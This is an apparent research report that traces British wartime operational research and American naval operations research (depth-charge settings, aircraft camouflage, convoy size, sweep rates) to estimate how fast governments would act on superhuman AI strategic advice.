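# Would governments act on superhuman AI advice? The precedents of wartime operations research and McNamara's systems analysis

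## The two kinds of analysis and the question put to them

Operations research and systems analysis both use data and calculation to advise the people who command armed forces or decide what those forces should consist of. British scientists developed operations research just before and during the Second World War. American analysts developed systems analysis from it after 1945, and Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961, gave its practitioners a powerful office in the Pentagon. This report uses their history to ask how soon a government would act on advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, held by a company or a state, if the system gave better strategic advice than any person could.

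Superhuman strategic advice means advice on war, diplomacy or policy that is reliably better than that of the best human advisers. This is a supposition, not a description of present systems. Whether governments would act on such advice still matters, because advice produces military or political power only when an institution carries it out. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) makes the same point about military AI in general: a model brings an advantage only once a force has built it into systems that act, and projects often fail before then, some because the model never leaves the laboratory. It adds that a force does not need the most advanced model, only a good enough one in use.

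If they are right, having better advice than rivals is worth much less to a government that takes two years to act on it than to one that takes a week. A longer delay also gives everyone else more warning, and the argument that AI advice will suddenly shift the balance of power depends on the delay being short. We need to time uptake, which is the process of turning a finding into an order that somebody carries out. A report that a minister reads and praises but does not act on has had no uptake.

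### What separates the two disciplines

Operations research (called operational research in Britain) uses mathematics and data from current operations to advise commanders on how to use the forces they have. Systems analysis compares alternative forces, weapons or policies by cost and effect, usually for decisions whose results are years away.

The two kinds of analysis differ first in their data. In a 1941 memorandum, which Majone (1981) discusses in *The Genesis of Applied Systems Analysis*, the physicist Patrick Blackett, who led several of the British wartime groups, argued that scientists should work in or near the operations room. The records of actual attacks were there, and secrecy kept them from the technical establishments that designed the weapons. Majone gives an example of how scientists could use these records. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more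 effective than weapon B, but in action B scores four successes and A only two. If crews used the two equally often and the department was right, each success had a 60 per cent chance of being A's, and A would still get two or fewer of the six about 18 per cent of the time. The command should therefore not switch to B yet, but the operations room will have more figures as attacks continue.

A systems analyst often has no such figures, because the weapons do not exist yet. Charles Hitch was an economist at RAND, a research corporation in California that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. His paper *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955) gives as a typical wartime problem the choice of the best formation for bombers attacking targets deep in Germany. The type and number of aircraft, the targets, the bombs and the enemy's defences were already fixed, so there were at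 most sixteen cases to work out. For a force two to fifteen years in the future, almost all of these become variables. Ten variables with two possible values each make 1,024 cases, and with four values each they make more than a million.

The two kinds of analysis also served different clients. A wartime scientist usually advised a commander who could change the orders himself and who knew what he wanted, such as the fewest bombers lost for a given amount of destruction. Nobody could state the purpose of the American air force of 1965 that plainly, because the best force for a nuclear war is not the best for a small one, and Hitch pointed out that no administration can bind the next to its strategy.

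The two kinds of analysis also differed in feedback, meaning results that arrive soon and clearly enough to show whether advice was right. Majone describes wartime operations as situations that kept repeating, so scientists could check a theory drawn from earlier attacks against later ones. A force planned for 1965 produces no results before 1965, and if its purpose is to deter a war, it may produce no clear ones even then.

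Hitch saw no line of demarcation between operations research and systems analysis. His RAND colleague Quade (1972), in *Systems Analysis*, no longer saw a reason to distinguish the two, since operations researchers had broadened their field until it covered the same ground. The distinction is still useful for studying uptake. Advice is probably adopted faster when the client can give the order and when results come back in time, and work at the two ends of the range differs in both respects.

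### From Biggin Hill to the Pentagon

British operational research grew out of radar. At the end of 1934 the Air Ministry, the department that ran the Royal Air Force (RAF), set up a committee on air defence chaired by the scientist Henry Tizard. By the end of July 1935 a small team on the Suffolk coast could detect aircraft up to 39 miles away, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). But the RAF still had to work out how to use a bomber's position to direct fighters to it. On 13 July 1936 Tizard asked the Deputy Chief of the Air Staff to approve interception trials, which began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, an airfield in Kent.

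Twenty-three days is quick, and the organisers did not wait for radar either. Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* notes that the trials still had no radar in April 1937. At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. Once the bombers could turn at will, the controllers on the ground had to keep working out new courses, and some interceptions failed. By April 1937, in 85 per cent of twenty experiments, the controllers brought fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing height, speed and course.

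One aid was the "Tizzy angle", a rule of thumb named after Tizard. The controller imagines a line from the fighter to the bomber and notes the angle between that line and the bomber's track. He sends the fighter at the same angle to the line, on the same side. The line and the two tracks make an isosceles triangle, so at equal speeds both aircraft reach its tip together. Each will have flown d / (2 cos θ), where d is the starting distance between them and θ is the angle, which must be less than 90 degrees. With 40 miles between them and an angle of 60 degrees, each flies 40 miles. If the bomber turns, the controller imagines another triangle. Grossman and Goldman credit the rule with raising the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the bomber's height was known, and with saving several minutes in setting the course. An early suggestion at Biggin Hill had been to supply automatic calculating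 equipment.

Accounts differ on how welcome the trials were. Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system* describes Tizard overcoming strong resistance from senior officers, but names none of them. Campbell quotes letters from July 1936 that show an Air Staff eager to help. She is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer who arranged the trials, and wants him to have more of the credit, but letters from the time are still better evidence of the Air Staff's attitude. They do not rule out sceptics elsewhere. She also quotes an explanation that the results were easy to adopt because capable men at squadron and sector level had solved the flying problems themselves, with little direction from above, so the methods suited the people who had to use them.

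The Air Ministry traces the name "operational research" to A. P. Rowe, a senior official at the Bawdsey radar research station, and to the air exercises of 1938, though some practitioners date it to 1937. One team from Bawdsey watched fighter controllers at work during the summer exercises and made recommendations, most of which the RAF adopted at once. In 1939 Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked for a permanent section of scientists at his headquarters, and he had one by the time war broke out that September.

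According to *The Origins of OR*, a guide from the American professional society INFORMS, "operations research" first meant research on fitting radar into air tactics. By 1941 it covered scientific help with tactics and planning of any kind, and much of it was plain data-gathering and basic statistics. Coastal Command formed its own section in June 1941, and Bomber Command did so in September. By March 1945 about 200 scientific officers were doing this work in RAF commands at home and overseas.

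After the war, RAND applied the same methods to broader problems and called the result systems analysis. It spread through the defence and aerospace industries. According to Quade, it then got its biggest boost when McNamara brought it to Washington, along with a group of analysts and economists to apply it.

### Four steps and three measures

A finding counts as taken up only if it gets through four steps: access, belief, decision and execution.

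Access means access to both the data and the person who decides. The head of an RAF operational research section normally ranked with a wing commander, below the heads of the staff branches he advised, but he had the right to see the commander-in-chief whenever he needed to. When Fighter Command's section briefly moved away from the operations and intelligence staffs in 1943, its work soon fell below standard. At a meeting that none of its section's scientists attended, Coastal Command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its 250-pound depth charge, a decision the Air Ministry later judged "almost certainly a mistake".

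The person who decides must then believe the finding, at least enough to risk something on it. This can take longer than the analysis did. Walton, who has studied Coastal Command's war against the U-boats, describes how evidence accumulated for a long time before the Air Staff would change the depth at which depth charges exploded. Even a familiar finding can meet disbelief. A RAND study in the early 1950s found that American interceptors should carry much heavier armament. Hitch was sure that some air force officers had already reached that conclusion without any formal analysis, but the doctrine did not change until RAND presented its study.

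Deciding is a separate step, because a commander can accept the analysts' figures and still choose otherwise. He may have reasons of politics or morale that the analysis left out, and he may be right. The scientists in the RAF commands rarely did more than advise. Systems analysis also left the choice to the decision-maker. Fisher (1966), in *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, wrote that its aim was to sharpen his intuition and judgment.

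The last step is execution, when crews have to retrain and factories have to deliver. Quade wanted analysts to allow for this from the start by estimating the chance that anyone would launch a project and see it through. Suppose one plan would be worth 100 if the organisation carried it out successfully, but has a 30 per cent chance of that, while another would be worth 50 and has an 80 per cent chance. The expected values are 30 and 40, so the second plan is the better advice, leaving aside any harm from failure. An AI adviser that kept proposing brilliant plans no ministry could execute would likewise not be giving superhuman advice in any useful sense.

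This report uses three measures to compare cases as different as a fighter controller's triangle and a decision about Vietnam. Uptake lag is the time between analysts presenting a finding to people who can act on it and someone carrying it out. Size of effect is the change in results that followed, as far as it can be separated from other causes. Level of decision is whether the decision was tactical (how a unit fights), operational (how a command uses its forces in a campaign) or strategic (what a government fights for and with what means). A short lag at the tactical level is weak evidence about how a cabinet would treat advice to end a war.

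Biggin Hill shows how the measures work. The level was tactical, and the effect was large if the figure of 90 per cent is right. The lag depends on whether it is measured to use at the airfield or across Fighter Command. At the airfield there was almost none, since the controllers who found out what worked could go on doing it. For the command as a whole, the Air Ministry describes eighteen months to two years of experiments and then a technique "ultimately adopted" throughout, in time for the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940. Going from first trial to general use therefore took under four years, for a simple method in a service that expected war and wanted the answer.

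### What counts as superior advice

Outcomes alone cannot show which advice was better. Hitch gives the example of two American election nights. In 1952 the UNIVAC computer correctly forecast the result from early returns, but the experts were so sure of their own view that they suppressed its forecast. In 1954 the broadcaster CBS used both UNIVAC and a group of political experts, and this time the computer was wildly wrong while the experts did not do too badly. The experts of 1952 rejected a forecast that turned out better than their own, but the computer was new and they had almost no record by which to judge it that evening. Anyone who concluded from 1952 that the computer should be believed would have been misled in 1954.

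Sound advice can also fail through bad luck. Hitch imagined a plan that rests on ten best guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and calculated that the chance of all ten being right is about half of one per cent. Some part of almost any long-range plan will therefore fail, whoever drew it up, and people can't judge from a single war whether a strategist was skilled or lucky, because it involves too few repetitions.

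Judging the historical cases fairly requires knowing both what happened and what a competent official would have concluded from the evidence available at the time. An official's rejection of a correct finding shows that governments ignore superior advice if he had the proof in his own files, but not if the evidence was thin.

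## How British analysts changed the war against the U-boats

In 1941 German submarines, or U-boats, sank about 2.17 million tons of shipping. Germany lost 35 boats that year, or one for every 62,000 tons sunk, by the Air Ministry's calculation. Baxter, a historian of wartime explosives, credits RAF Coastal Command, whose aircraft mainly protected shipping, with only one U-boat before 1942. By 1944 about 40 per cent of the command's attacks on visible U-boats sank the boat, and its Operational Research Section claimed some of the credit. Three of the section's studies, and a fourth by its founder Patrick Blackett after he had moved to the Admiralty, show how findings became orders and how long that took.

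### Scientists at headquarters

Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command in March 1941, and its operational research section started work under him in June. According to Lancaster University, the section averaged 16 members and never had more than 25. A recruit quoted by HistoryNet counted physicists, mathematicians, astronomers and biologists among them. Blackett cared less about what they had studied than about whether they would question the rules. The section designed the form crews used to report attacks and put the answers on punched cards, but it left routine statistics to a separate office.

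Blackett's 1941 memorandum argued for putting scientists near the operations room and described what they should do there. They should first take the records of some operation, such as six months of attacks on U-boats, and explain the results in numbers. He thought this analysis was valuable in itself, because staffs often did not know what their own forces were achieving. Only after it should the scientists think about changing the tactics. When officers disagreed over whether A or B was better, the scientist should work out, for example, how much better A was in January and how much worse in June. This would help the services avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

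H. Larnder, who took over the section at the end of 1942, wrote rules for getting a report accepted. The author should consult the officers concerned while drafting, so that they had little left to object to. He should then send the report up with their comments attached. If he wanted action, he should estimate what it would gain. Inside the command he could be as blunt as he liked, a freedom Larnder compared to a court jester's. For outside readers he had to rewrite the report so that nobody could tell what Coastal Command had been doing badly. If the air staff would not back a report that the section wanted to send out, Larnder considered that the section's failure. Much of the section's advice reached the staff in notes or conversations rather than reports.

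The command's fastest recorded response to the section's advice took six weeks. Early in 1942 the section compared the average distances at which different squadrons' radar picked up targets. No. 502 Squadron, the only one properly trained for night work over the Bay of Biscay, had by far the worst results, and within six weeks the command had withdrawn it for new equipment. The command followed other advice only in part. In 1944 the section found that radar operators were at their best after about 15 minutes and poor after 40, and it recommended watches of no more than half an hour. The command, which had been keeping operators on for well over an hour, accepted the evidence and ordered a change every 45 minutes.

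Blackett wrote after the war that the research groups had found the really vital problems themselves rather than being given them by the service staffs. Some officers disliked this independence. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett complained that scientists had preconceived ideas and set out to prove them. Sir John Slessor, who took over Coastal Command in February 1943, opposed the scientists' recommendation to assign bombers to hunting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. He later wrote that statistics were invaluable but that it was dangerous to imagine anyone could forecast the result of a battle "by doing sums".

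### Depth charges

A depth charge is a bomb that explodes at a chosen depth. Early in the war, Coastal Command set its charges for 100 to 150 feet. According to *Blackett's War*, McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, aircraft arrived overhead an average of 50 seconds after a U-boat disappeared, and the staff based the setting on their estimate of how deep a boat could go in that time. The boat could also have turned in any direction, so they advised crews to spread their charges widely, but the crews damaged few boats.

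The physicist E. J. Williams, who later succeeded Blackett as head of the section, went through the reports of these attacks, which Baxter numbers at 215 up to May 1941. About 1 per cent had definitely sunk a U-boat and another 2.5 per cent had probably done so. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than fifteen seconds. Williams estimated that such a boat was about ten times as good a target as one that had been under for longer, because the attacking crew still knew where it was. The staff had chosen a depth to suit the average boat, which was hardly worth attacking.

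The standard 250-pound charge also had a very short reach. Experiments suggested that it would sink a boat only within 15 to 20 feet, and Hendrie, who had flown with Coastal Command, puts the average from operational records at about 19 feet in his thesis, *Coastal Command 1939-1945*. Assuming a radius of 20 feet, a charge exploding at 100 feet was deadly from 80 to 120 feet down, far below any boat on the surface, while one exploding at 25 feet was deadly from 5 to 45 feet. A bigger explosion at the old depth would not have solved the problem, because the section found that the force fell off roughly with the square of the distance. A charge would have needed something like 25 times the force to kill at 100 feet instead of 20.

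Williams recommended setting the depth charges to explode at 25 feet and dropping them closer together. He expected the share of attacks that destroyed a U-boat to rise from 1 or 2 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1939 | An RAF paper points out that many U-boats are on or near the surface when aircraft attack | Air Ministry |
| August 1940 | Coastal Command obtains 700 depth charges from the navy | Baxter |
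| Summer 1941 | The Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Committee accepts Williams's report and chooses 50 feet as a first step | Baxter |
| 29 November 1941 | Coastal Command's naval liaison officer comments on a fuse that works at 26 to 30 feet | Hendrie |
| End of 1941 | Crews have the 50-foot setting, but errors in the fuses can make the real depth about 65 feet | Lancaster University |
| June 1942 | Engineers have cured the faults in the shallow fuse | Hendrie |
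| July 1942 | A fuse for 25 feet becomes available | Air Ministry |
| Summer 1942 | The 25-foot setting is in general service | Baxter |
| January 1945 | Charges explode at an average of 19 feet | Hendrie |

The Air Ministry's history leaves out the 50-foot step and says that no charge could then explode at less than 100 feet. If crews did have the 50-foot setting, it did them little good, because a charge that went off at 65 feet was deadly only from 45 to 85 feet and so still missed a boat on the surface.

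The recommended 25-foot setting therefore took about a year to reach the squadrons. Doubt can explain only the first four or five months of that delay, since officers were already discussing a fuse for less than 30 feet by the end of November 1941. Early in 1942 Captain George Creasy, the Admiralty's director of anti-submarine warfare, wrote that he was "absolutely convinced" of the case. He thought that with the 25-foot setting and a better explosive, many of the boats seriously damaged in the previous six months would have been kills. For the other seven or eight months everyone was waiting for a working fuse, and better analysis in 1941 would not have shortened that wait unless the analysts had also designed the fuse.

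The paper of December 1939 had already made two of Williams's main points, that many boats were near the surface and that attacks on deep ones achieved little. The air staff also knew the importance of surfaced boats, but the depth settings didn't change. Nobody could have acted on the paper at once, because the command had few depth charges before the autumn of 1940. But for most of a year after that, before Williams started, the command had both the charges and the argument, and nobody at headquarters had the job of using the argument to decide how the charges were set.

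The section also wanted a stronger explosive. The chance of catching a boat grows with the cube of the lethal radius, so a 20 per cent longer radius raises the chance by about three-quarters. The best filling was Torpex, a mixture of TNT, aluminium powder and a scarce explosive called RDX. Sir Philip Joubert, then head of Coastal Command, agreed with his scientists and asked the Air Ministry for RDX in September 1941. Within a week the ministry offered him a weaker filling instead, because it wanted the RDX for bombs. Blackett, by then at the Admiralty, urged that the ministry be pressed "again and again" to release some of the RDX it was keeping for its "big and beautiful bombs". The first Torpex charges reached the squadrons in April 1942, seven months after Joubert's request, and only in small quantities. Joubert could change his crews' tactics himself, but he needed the ministry's consent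 to get RDX.

By August 1942 he had his shallow fuses and his Torpex, but only 6 per cent of attacks succeeded, when he had expected at least 20. He concluded that the charge was too weak and pressed for the 600-pound bomb that the Air Ministry later judged a mistake, while his scientists blamed the aim. Crews reported that they usually missed by about 20 yards, and the air staff believed them, but photographs of attacks showed typical errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight. Crews had orders to aim ahead of a moving boat, and they were aiming too far ahead, so the centre of their pattern fell about 60 yards in front of the conning tower.

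Joubert was wrong about the remedy, but he had good reason to be sceptical, because Williams had promised 10 to 20 per cent and the command was getting 6 or 7. The section had also underestimated the aiming errors, and it changed its advice on spacing once it had measured them. Williams had wanted the charges closer together in 1941, but the section now calculated that increasing the gap from 36 feet to 100 would raise kills from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks, because a longer line of charges makes up for a poor aim. Coastal Command agreed in March 1943 and issued the section's report as a tactical memorandum. The dispute over the bomb had begun to sharpen in the second half of 1942, and photographs settled much of it within months.

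### White aircraft

To attack a U-boat on the surface, an aircraft had to get close before the lookouts saw it. The section analysed sightings up to May 1941. In nearly 40 per cent of them the boat was already diving when the aircrew first saw it, and in another 20 per cent only the periscope was showing. So at least 60 per cent of the boats had seen the aircraft first, not counting those that dived in time to escape notice. HistoryNet describes Blackett reaching a similar conclusion on the back of an envelope in April 1941. He worked out from the hours that aircraft flew and the time that U-boats spent on the surface that crews should have been seeing four times as many U-boats as they were.

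Many of the aircraft were bombers with black undersides, which hid them from searchlights. By day, a lookout saw them against a bright, usually cloudy sky. The only light on the underside came up from the sea, at about one-twentieth of the sky's brightness. White paint could therefore make the aircraft less conspicuous, but even a perfect white surface would look dark against the sky.

HistoryNet credits Blackett with the change, but according to the Air Ministry's account, No. 15 Group, one of the command's own formations, had asked to paint its aircraft's undersides light blue in the spring of 1941, before the section existed. The scientists encouraged the experiments, and by the end of the year the command's aircraft were white underneath and on the sides. The lag was about six months, even though the change didn't depend on factory production and airmen already wanted something similar.

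Estimates of the gain from repainting the aircraft differ widely. Walton puts it at 20 per cent more detections of boats that had not yet submerged, and adds that a decline in the training of U-boat crews may have contributed. HistoryNet says that the share of surfaced boats escaping detection fell from over two-thirds to as little as 10 per cent in the best conditions. Walton's figure is safer, because HistoryNet compares the best conditions after the change with all conditions before it, which would make almost any change look good. Paint that still left the aircraft darker than the sky is also unlikely to have had so large an effect.

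### More flying from the same squadrons

Coastal Command was always short of aircraft. In 1942 Williams began a study of how to get more flying out of those it had, and Cecil Gordon, a biologist, ran it. A report of 15 November 1942 tracked each aircraft's time in the air, under repair, waiting for parts, and ready but unused. Maintenance work rises with the hours flown, but the RAF staffed its squadrons by their number of aircraft. Gordon's group also found that a squadron did not fly most when it had the most aircraft ready. Aircraft that sit ready on the ground create no work for the mechanics, so a squadron flying as much as it can will always have some under maintenance.

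The section tried this on No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers, and drew up the flying plan itself. The squadron flew whenever the weather allowed and added one sortie per flying day until there was always an aircraft waiting for a mechanic. An observer recorded the state of every aircraft each half-hour. The maintenance organisation hardly changed, but in three of the five months the squadron beat its own previous record for flying per aircraft by 61 per cent, and the best average of any squadron by 79 per cent.

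This was advice at the operational level, but nobody else had run such a system, so the scientists also had to help design the staff procedures for introducing it everywhere. The work eventually occupied the largest group in the section. HistoryNet says that the method doubled each aircraft's monthly hours and that all of Coastal Command's units soon adopted it. The trial results support a smaller gain, though still a very large one for a change in planning. Gordon was abrasive, and one officer called him a "marvelously efficient chap" but no gentleman.

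The method spread less easily outside Coastal Command. Each research section answered only to its own commander-in-chief, so its scientists had good access to him but none to other commanders. By mid-1943 the Air Ministry was aware that planned flying needed direction across the commands. Transport Command got its own section in May 1944, under a scientist who had worked with Gordon. Technical officers there liked its reports on maintenance, but senior officers tended to feel that the scientists were going beyond their role as advisers.

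### Bigger convoys

In January 1942 Blackett moved to the Admiralty as head of naval operational research. While studying how well escorts protected convoys, the groups of merchant ships that sailed together under guard, he found that the number of ships lost per convoy hardly depended on the convoy's size. The navy's doctrine favoured smaller convoys.

Suppose a convoy loses four ships on a crossing whether it has 40 ships or 80. Sending 80 ships as one convoy instead of two convoys of 40 would then halve the losses, from eight ships to four, without any extra escorts.

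Blackett found the pattern in the figures, and another analyst later explained it. Merchant ships fill the inside of a convoy while the escorts guard its edge. Doubling the number of ships at the same spacing doubles the area but lengthens the perimeter only about 1.4 times (the square root of two). If two convoys with six escorts each combine, twelve escorts guard a perimeter 1.4 times as long, so the gaps between them shrink by about 30 per cent and a U-boat has more trouble getting in. Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, adds that a successful attack sank one ship on average, so having more ships in the middle did not increase the number sunk.

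Blackett knew he was asking the navy to reverse its policy in the middle of the campaign because of a statistical pattern. Before recommending the change, he asked himself which size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to cross to America. The Admiralty took his advice, which required no new equipment and came from someone already on its staff.

Waters dates the proof to early 1943, so the order cannot have come before then. The Germans withdrew their U-boats from the North Atlantic convoy routes in May. McCue credits the larger convoys with a dramatic fall in losses, but they had at most a few months to contribute to that spring's victory, and much else was changing at the time. It is plausible that they also reduced losses later in the war, but that effect is hard to measure because U-boats were attacking far fewer convoys by then.

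A longer delay came before anyone made the discovery. First World War records in the basement of the building where Blackett's group worked showed that in 1918 Mediterranean convoys, which averaged 7.5 ships, lost ships at twice the rate of Atlantic convoys, which averaged 15. Waters believes that anyone who had known of these records could have found the rule in hours, a year earlier. But he was a naval historian arguing that staffs need historians, and his own experience weakens his claim. He had the two loss rates for several years without understanding them, until a physicist, W. E. Dawson, told him that the rate falls as the convoy grows.

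A question about escorts led Blackett to ask how big a convoy should be, which no one had asked him. An AI system that answered only what officials asked would probably have stopped at the question about escorts.

### How much of the gain came from analysis

The share of attacks that sank a U-boat is a better test of the section's work than the number of boats sunk. The command learned from codebreaking where to send its aircraft, and more aircraft meant more attacks, but neither made a given attack much more likely to succeed. The share rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to 7 per cent in late 1942, about 30 per cent between July and October 1943 and about 40 per cent in 1944. Part of the jump after 1942 comes from a change in counting, because the 7 per cent covers all attacks and the later figures cover only attacks on boats that the aircrew could see.

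Blackett gave most of the credit to tactics. He wrote after the war that captured U-boat crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive, when in fact "we had only turned a depth-setting adjuster" from 100 feet to 25. Baxter points out that the prisoners were right about the explosive. It was called Torpex, and Blackett himself had lobbied for it. The adjuster also had no 25-foot setting until the summer of 1942.

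Torpex and the new fuses arrived within about three months of each other, so the kill rate reflects both, but a rough calculation can estimate Torpex's share. Hendrie thinks it was likely 30 per cent more powerful than the old filling, while Baxter puts the figure at 50 per cent. If the lethal radius grows with the square root of the explosive's strength, and the chance of a kill with the cube of the radius, Torpex alone would have multiplied kills by between 1.5 and 1.8. Kills rose from 1 per cent of attacks, or 3.5 per cent if probable kills are included, to 7 per cent. Even the smaller rise is a doubling, so by this estimate the shallower setting also contributed. Joubert, who by then had no wish to flatter his scientists, thought the new setting had probably done at least as much as Torpex.

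Most of the later improvement came from better aim. The scientists measured the aiming error, but instructors and crews had to correct it, with far more practice on the bombing ranges. The section was less successful with equipment. It put much effort into one low-level bombsight that failed and was pessimistic about the one that eventually worked. Crews sank more U-boats aiming by eye than with any sight. German tactics also contributed, because from April 1943 many U-boats stayed on the surface to fight back, which made them easier to hit. However, Walton reports that in July and August they shot down about 11 per cent of the aircraft that attacked.

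The other gains can be multiplied together. If white paint brought 20 per cent more detections, planned flying 61 per cent more hours and wider spacing 35 per cent more kills per attack, the same force would sink about 2.6 times as many boats, before counting the new depth setting. This is probably too high for the command as a whole, because the flying figure comes from the best three months of one squadron and the section calculated the spacing figure in advance. Even half of the improvement would have been a large gain from the work of sixteen scientists.

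None of this shows how much analysis contributed to the battle as a whole. In the spring of 1943 the Allies could again read German naval signals, after losing that ability for most of 1942. They also had more escorts, aircraft with the range to cover the middle of the Atlantic, and radar on a wavelength that U-boats could not yet detect. Walton, who rates the section's contribution highly, accepts that other factors may have been decisive.

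The section's advice was also more useful because its opponent had nothing like it. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, did not turn to scientists and engineers for better submarines until the summer of 1943. In 1944, boats came into service with a snorkel, a tube that let them run their diesel engines under water. They seldom had to surface, and Coastal Command's kills fell sharply. The shallow fuse and the white paint had depended on U-boats spending much of their time on the surface.

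## How the American services took up the method

The United States entered the war in December 1941 with more than two years of British experience to draw on. The US Navy copied the British way of organising scientists within weeks of an officer's request. But it took four months to start sailing merchant ships in convoy along the American east coast, a practice Britain had adopted on a large scale in 1917.

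### Morse's group

Captain Wilder Baker ran the Atlantic Fleet's Anti-Submarine Warfare Unit, a small office in Boston. According to HistoryNet, he had spent two months in Britain and met Blackett there. On 16 March 1942 he asked the Navy's coordinator of research for a section like Coastal Command's. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report 1 DEC 45* (1945) reprints his letter. Baker called the British analyses invaluable, but he questioned whether the Navy should accept a foreign service's conclusions when no American body could check them against the data. He also had so little data of his own that he could not tell his commander-in-chief how many hours aircraft had flown on patrol or how many submarines they had sighted. He wanted ten men, five to keep statistics and five to analyse them, and quoted a Coastal Command memorandum that suggested recruiting mathematicians, lawyers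 and chess players.

Baker reasonably wanted an American check, since the British figures came from British crews and aircraft. A government that received strategic advice from another country's AI system, or a company's, would have the same reason to want its own check, and would need time to build one.

The group started work in April under Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Baker knew from his work on underwater sound. Many of the best scientists were already working on radar or the atomic bomb, so Morse took two months to recruit half a dozen, some of whom he poached from other projects. Columbia University employed them under a contract with the government's civilian research agency, so the Navy didn't have to. In June most of the group moved to Washington to join the staff of Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet, and became the Anti-Submarine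 Warfare Operations Research Group (ASWORG).

Officers showed the scientists a room full of reports on every action against enemy submarines, "real or imagined", as Morse put it. He supposed that the Navy expected them to read it all and occasionally make a pronouncement, which the officers would carry out if they agreed with it. The scientists asked to think first, and spent a week working out how often an aircraft ought to find a U-boat. Their answer didn't match the pilots' reports, and they decided to believe their theory. They had some reason to distrust the reports, because one pilot told them he "didn't think anyone ever read those damned reports". The group then had to persuade crews to record the facts that mattered. McCue sees a national difference here, since Blackett's people in Britain started from the figures and found a theory later, if at all.

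Morse also had a good argument for why the Navy needed analysts. An infantryman who survives his first fights learns from them, but the crew of a patrol aircraft might see one submarine in the whole war. Morse concluded that there was no such thing as an experienced anti-submarine crew. Only somebody who read every crew's reports could learn which tactics worked, and few officers had enough experience of their own to contradict him.

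In June 1942 two members went to the New York headquarters of the Eastern Sea Frontier, the command responsible for the coast from Canada to northern Florida, and one went to Miami. They saw the operational records and helped plan operations. Others later worked in Trinidad, Brazil and Casablanca. The man in Casablanca helped lay out a barrier of aircraft and destroyers across the Strait of Gibraltar, which trapped three submarines.

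### A place in the Tenth Fleet

In *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), Morse and his colleague George Kimball describe an analyst at an army field kitchen who saw soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits. Two tubs were for washing and two for rinsing, but washing took three times as long as rinsing. He suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, which in theory raises the flow by half, and the queue practically disappeared. Morse and Kimball point out that some of the soldiers may have noticed the same thing, but the analyst told someone with the authority to change the arrangement.

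King gave ASWORG access to someone with authority over the war against the U-boats. The U.S. Navy's *US Tenth Fleet History* dates the formal creation of the Tenth Fleet to 20 May 1943. The fleet had no ships of its own, but it had access to all intelligence about U-boats and could direct the Navy's ships to attack them. In July King made ASWORG part of it. Unlike the RAF's research sections, which each served a single command, Morse's group now advised an organisation responsible for the whole American campaign.

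The group gave up some freedom in return. King's directive required it to route its business through the Tenth Fleet, partly for security and partly to stop unchecked information from spreading. Members could still exchange memoranda on subjects the fleet had approved.

The group's studies of search went into the Navy's anti-submarine doctrine, Fleet Tactical Publication No. 223. The group reported that the fleet adopted most of its recommendations on search after officers had reviewed them. The best example of fast uptake is its work on the German acoustic torpedo, which steered towards the sound of a ship. Members worked out the weapon's probable design from prisoners' statements and other intelligence, and persuaded a laboratory to build a replica of its controls. By the time the Germans had the torpedo in full production, Britain and the United States were producing a simple countermeasure,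 and the torpedo hit only one or two destroyers a month. The group had an interest in reporting such successes, but King evidently valued its work. In August 1945, when it had about 70 scientists and cost about $800,000 a year, he asked to keep a quarter of it in peacetime, and the Secretary of the Navy approved two days later.

### The sweep rate

The theory that Morse's group worked out in its first weeks concerned how much sea an aircraft really searches. Richardson, in *Search Theory*, dates many of the field's basic ideas to the spring of 1942. The number of sightings in a month is a poor measure of how well crews search, because it also rises with the hours they fly and with the number of U-boats present. Morse and Kimball therefore used the operational sweep rate:

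Q = (C × A) / (N × T)

C is the number of contacts with the enemy, A is the area in square miles, N is the average number of enemy vessels in that area, and T is the total hours of searching. The result is the area that one aircraft effectively searches in an hour.

Suppose aircraft fly 1,000 hours in a month over the Bay of Biscay, an area of 130,000 square miles, while an average of 13 U-boats are there, and the crews make 30 sightings. The sweep rate is 30 × 130,000 / (13 × 1,000), or 300 square miles an hour. The monthly figures are illustrative, but RAF aircraft did achieve a rate of about 300 there in the first half of 1942 and again in the first half of 1943.

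The theoretical rate is 2Rv, where R is how far the crew can detect a target on either side and v is the aircraft's speed. A patrol aircraft flew at about 150 knots, and its crew could see a surfaced U-boat about 10 miles away, so it should have swept a strip 20 miles wide and covered 3,000 square miles an hour. At that rate, the crews in the example would have made 300 sightings instead of 30.

Analysts often had to guess the number of U-boats, so they looked only for large gaps between observed and theoretical sweep rates. Morse and Kimball thought that if the two rates were within a factor of three, improving the details would hardly help. In some areas, American submarines hunting merchant ships should in theory have swept 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day and did roughly that, so there was no point in retraining their lookouts.

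Anti-submarine aircraft fell far short of the theoretical rate, achieving about a tenth of it in two of three neighbouring sea areas. In one of these, the rate jumped in May, when U-boats came closer to shore and stayed on the surface longer to find more ships. It fell again in June, after air attacks had made the U-boats more cautious. Morse and Kimball concluded that the U-boats' diving probably accounted for at least a factor of three in the shortfall. They blamed part of the rest on poorly trained lookouts, who might fly for six months without seeing anything. From similar cases, they estimated that devoting a tenth of the flying effort to well-planned practice could improve results by a factor of two to four.

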